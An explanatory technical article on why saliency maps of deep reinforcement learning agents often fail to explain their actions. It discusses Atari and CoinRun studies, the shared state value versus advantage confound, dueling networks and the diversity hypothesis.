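Rupprecht and colleagues used guided backpropagation on the agents whose images had failed. They judged its maps precise, with most of the weight in Seaquest on the submarine and nearby enemies. They used the maps to train a generator, a network that compresses game frames and reconstructs them. An ordinary generator tends to leave out the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the average error. They therefore multiplied each pixel's error by the map's strength at that pixel. They also penalised reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs.

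To test the generator, they let agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives average game scores over 20 runs.

| Frames the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Ordinary generator | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Generator with error weighted by the map | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Generator with weighted error and output penalty | 14 | 109 | 31 |

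The weighting helped most in Pong, where the agent depends on a tiny object, so the maps must have marked pixels that the agent needed, even if its features were simple. An edge filter might also have marked the ball, so the result doesn't show that the maps reflect what the agent had learned. It also doesn't show which action the ball made more likely. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods may be poor at explaining a network's reasoning, and say they used the maps only to focus the reconstruction.

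### The agent that ran out of oxygen

Rupprecht and colleagues used the generator to search for game frames instead of arbitrary pixels, changing its 100 internal values until the reconstructed frame had a high Q-value for a chosen action. In Seaquest, many of the resulting frames showed low oxygen, whichever action they chose. Surfacing is the only sensible action in such a state, so they inferred that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly by suffocation rather than by hitting enemies.

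The agent's play confirms the diagnosis, but the images could have other explanations. Each Q-value includes the state value, so the search can raise any action's Q-value by finding a state that is good whatever the agent does. This would make the images for different actions alike, but it doesn't explain why they show low oxygen. The generator might explain that, because it learned from 10,000 frames of the agent's play, and an agent that often suffocates produces many frames with low oxygen. Frames generated without maximising any action's Q-value would show how common low oxygen is by default.

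### A small advantage on top of a large state value

Suppose a submarine has only two actions, and an enemy on the right makes "left" slightly better:

Q(left) = 10 × oxygen + 0.1 × enemy

Q(right) = 10 × oxygen − 0.1 × enemy

| | Oxygen | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of Q(left) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of Q(right) | 10 | −0.1 |
| Left minus right | 0 | 0.2 |

With full oxygen (1) and an enemy present (1), the Q-values are 10.1 for left and 9.9 for right, so the agent goes left. Halving the oxygen lowers them to 5.1 and 4.9, but the agent still goes left and the margin is still 0.2. Removing the enemy makes both Q-values 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. Yet the map for each action scores oxygen 100 times as high as the enemy, and the two maps look the same. Only the contrastive map, computed from the difference between the two Q-values, shows the enemy.

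The imbalance can be even larger in a real agent. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that in Seaquest the average gap between the best and second-best Q-values was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. The ratio is about 1 to 375, compared with 1 to 50 in the example. The agent was a double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values.

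These figures don't directly measure the gradients' sizes. If Q(left) were 15 + 0.02 × enemy and Q(right) were 15 − 0.02 × enemy, the state value would be just as dominant, but both maps would highlight only the enemy because the 15 is constant. A shared state value hides the reasons for an action only if it changes with the pixels much more than the advantages do.

The average gap also combines decisive frames with many in which the choice of action hardly matters. A correct action-discriminative map would highlight almost nothing in the frames where it hardly matters. Wang and colleagues add that when gaps are this small, a little noise during training can change which action ranks first. The agent's choice may then have no explanation that makes sense in terms of the game.

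### Separate maps for value and advantage

Wang and colleagues designed the dueling network to estimate the two parts separately. After the shared convolutional layers, one branch outputs the state value V and another outputs an advantage A for each action. The network combines them as

Q(a) = V + A(a) − average of A over all actions

Without the last term, the network could add 5 to V and subtract 5 from every advantage without changing any Q-value, so the split between V and the advantages would be arbitrary. With this design, researchers can compute a saliency map for each branch separately.

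They computed input gradients for both branches in Enduro, a racing game, and showed the maps for two moments. The value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlighted little when the road ahead was clear, but it highlighted a car directly in front of the player. We would expect this if the ordinary Q-value map mixes useful information about the action with information about the state. However, two chosen moments are weak evidence, and the advantage outputs can still share a term unless their average has been subtracted.

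Rosynski and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own agents and saw smaller differences. In Breakout, the guided map for the advantages emphasised the paddle slightly more. The map for the state value emphasised the top of the wall, where a ball that breaks through earns many points. In Seaquest, the input gradient marked the submarine more for the advantages and the oxygen bar more for the state value, though both maps were very noisy.

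They suggest another reason why Grad-CAM did not single out the fish that influenced an action. Grad-CAM combines many feature maps, and this averaging may make decisive features hard to tell from other features the agent recognises. If so, the failure is partly due to the saliency method rather than the agent.

### Actors don't need the state value

The shared-value explanation fits DQN better than actor-critic agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the actor and critic as separate learned functions, which may use separate networks or share their lower layers. The softmax over the actor's logits cancels any amount added equally to all of them, so the actor does not need the state value. But Rosynski and colleagues also saw no link between map and action in their actor-critic agents, which were two of the four they studied. A large state value in the output is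 therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Shared lower layers could still mix the two kinds of information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with shared and separate layers on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It estimated how much information the learned features contain about several quantities. The table shows how the separate networks differed from a shared one for agents trained with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm.

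| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| The state value | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The separate actor's features contained more information about actions, which supports the idea that sharing layers with a critic displaces this information. But they also contained more information about the state value. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to the frames. The critic influences how the policy develops, and the agent then visits states whose frames contain more information about their value. The share of this information that the actor's features kept hardly changed.

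A separate actor thus still contains value information, but that information need not affect its logits, since later layers can ignore it. The study didn't compute saliency maps, so we can't tell from it whether maps of separate actors show the reasons for an action more clearly.

### How a state value brings in the background

The state value can also make an agent respond to things that have no influence on the game. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) shows two levels of the game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. The best first move in both is to the right. A standard agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. It receives a reward of 10 only at the end of each level.

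With a discount factor of 0.99, the first scene has a value of 7.9 and the second 6.1. The agent cannot see how far away the goal is, so it can predict these values only by recognising the level, for example by its black or blue background. A map of either Q-value may then correctly highlight the background, although the background does not affect which move is best. The advantages depend much less on the number of steps left, and Raileanu and Fergus found that equivalent scenes with very different values can have the same advantages.

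This problem depends on how many different levels the agent trains on. An agent trained on 200 levels, as theirs was, can memorise the backgrounds and the lengths that go with them, which it can't do if almost every level is new.

### CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied how narrow training data affects an agent's features. Their agent played CoinRun, in which a character runs past enemies and circular saws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. They trained a convolutional actor-critic network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The coin is the only reward, so the state value estimates the chance of reaching it, with some discounting for time.

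They applied Integrated Gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. The scores therefore divide the difference between the state value and its baseline level among the activations. A positive score means that the activation raised the state value, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

The layer has 32 channels, too many to show at once, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. They collected scores from a few thousand frames, separated the positive scores from the negative ones, and found patterns that mostly corresponded to single channels. They gave each pattern a colour and looked up the frames that activated it most strongly. Several patterns matched types of object, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left.

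They tested two of these patterns by changing the next layer's weights so that it ignored them. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Saw pattern removed | Left-moving enemy pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

The agent used the patterns to avoid these particular dangers, so features found by explaining the state value also affected its actions. But it also had other ways to detect the dangers. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the agent without the saw pattern hit visible ones.

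The state value could also change without affecting play. In one frame, the network apparently misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. A saliency map of the state value would correctly mark that shape but would not explain the agent's action.

### The diversity hypothesis

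Hilton and colleagues found these patterns in only the third of the five convolutional layers. That layer seemed to detect objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomises. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. With little variation, a network can memorise its training situations instead of learning general features. Hilton and colleagues expect enough variation to produce interpretable features often, but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

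They tested the idea by limiting the number of training levels. They trained two agents for each number, and two researchers judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were. The table gives the averages, with the range of the four judgements in brackets.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
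| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so success on those levels is a poor measure of whether an agent has learned general features. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the state value rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. This agent's saliency maps highlighted irrelevant background objects.

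The judgements have weaknesses. Hilton and colleagues did not know how many levels each agent had seen, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of its state value. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Another problem is that the score depended partly on whether the maps made sense, and highlighting the background counted against a feature. If an agent uses the background to count steps, a map that highlights it is correct, even if it looks wrong. The experiment shows that narrow data produce strange features, not that saliency maps describe them badly. It also used only maps of the state value, so it doesn't test whether more levels would give clearer maps of the reasons for an action.

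Limited variation can also make the scores arbitrary. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the estimate of success should rise by 2 percentage points there. One network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Their predictions are equally good, but the second network's map shows the wall lowering the estimate. Hilton and colleagues suggest that such correlations explain why some scores had unexpected signs.

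### Useful maps and meaningless images from one network

Activation maximisation also failed on the CoinRun agent, producing only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues changed the random shifts, penalised extreme colours and tried other quantities to maximise. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated object designs or with noise in the frames, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of these changes noticeably improved the images.

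Yet the same agent's maps had identified saws and enemies well enough for the researchers to remove its response to them. Failed images therefore don't imply that a network lacks usable features, so Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment gives much less support to the simple-features explanation.

Hilton and colleagues nevertheless give a similar explanation. They think CoinRun requires so little visual skill that the network can recognise objects by small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work in the game but behave unpredictably in the much larger space of images that activation maximisation searches. Consistent with this, the ten strongest combinations of position and pattern in one example frame made up more than 80% of the total absolute score. A saliency map of such a network may correctly mark a few pixels that mean little to a person.

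The failed images are also hard to explain under the diversity hypothesis, because randomly generated object designs made the frames more varied but did not help. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variation may matter only when the task forces the agent to deal with it.

### Separating the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions, so one experiment could compare them. Researchers could train Q-learning agents with the same design on CoinRun, varying the number of levels and how hard the objects are to recognise. For each agent, they would compute one saliency map for the chosen action's Q-value and another for the difference between that Q-value and the next highest. They would then remove the object each map ranked highest and count how often this changed the agent's choice, compared with removing a random object.

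| Explanation | Change that should improve the maps most |
|---|---|
| Simple features | Objects that small groups of pixels cannot identify |
| Shared state value | Explaining the difference between two Q-values of the same agent |
| Narrow training data | More levels, with the same kinds of object |

The comparison has to vary the number of training levels and the choice of output (a single Q-value or the difference between two) together, because their effects can interact. When an agent trains on few levels, memorised backgrounds may affect its Q-values through the state value, and subtracting one Q-value from another would then remove much of the damage. If saliency maps of these differences also improve with more levels, the narrow data must have harmed the advantages too. Adding actor-critic agents would show how much of the problem remains when the output needs no state value.

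SARFA had higher advantage scores in three of the four games Huber and colleagues tested, which suggests that removing the shared part helps. But those tests used methods that alter the input, and they did not vary the training data.

More recent studies cover only parts of this experiment. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) applied Grad-CAM and LRP to five agents, one of them based on a transformer, in randomly generated environments. One of its measures, attention diversity, records how widely the highlighting spreads across a frame, but not what favoured one action over another. Garcin and colleagues varied the size of their networks, but only up to about 5 million parameters.

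Neither study tests language models trained with reinforcement learning. The shared-value explanation should be weaker for these models if they choose each token with a softmax and are trained as actors, because their logits then don't have to contain the state value. Language models also learn from far more varied data than Atari agents do. But tokens can still share features, such as being a verb, so a saliency map of one token's logit could fail to show why the model chose that token, even if the model has rich features and its output contains no state value.
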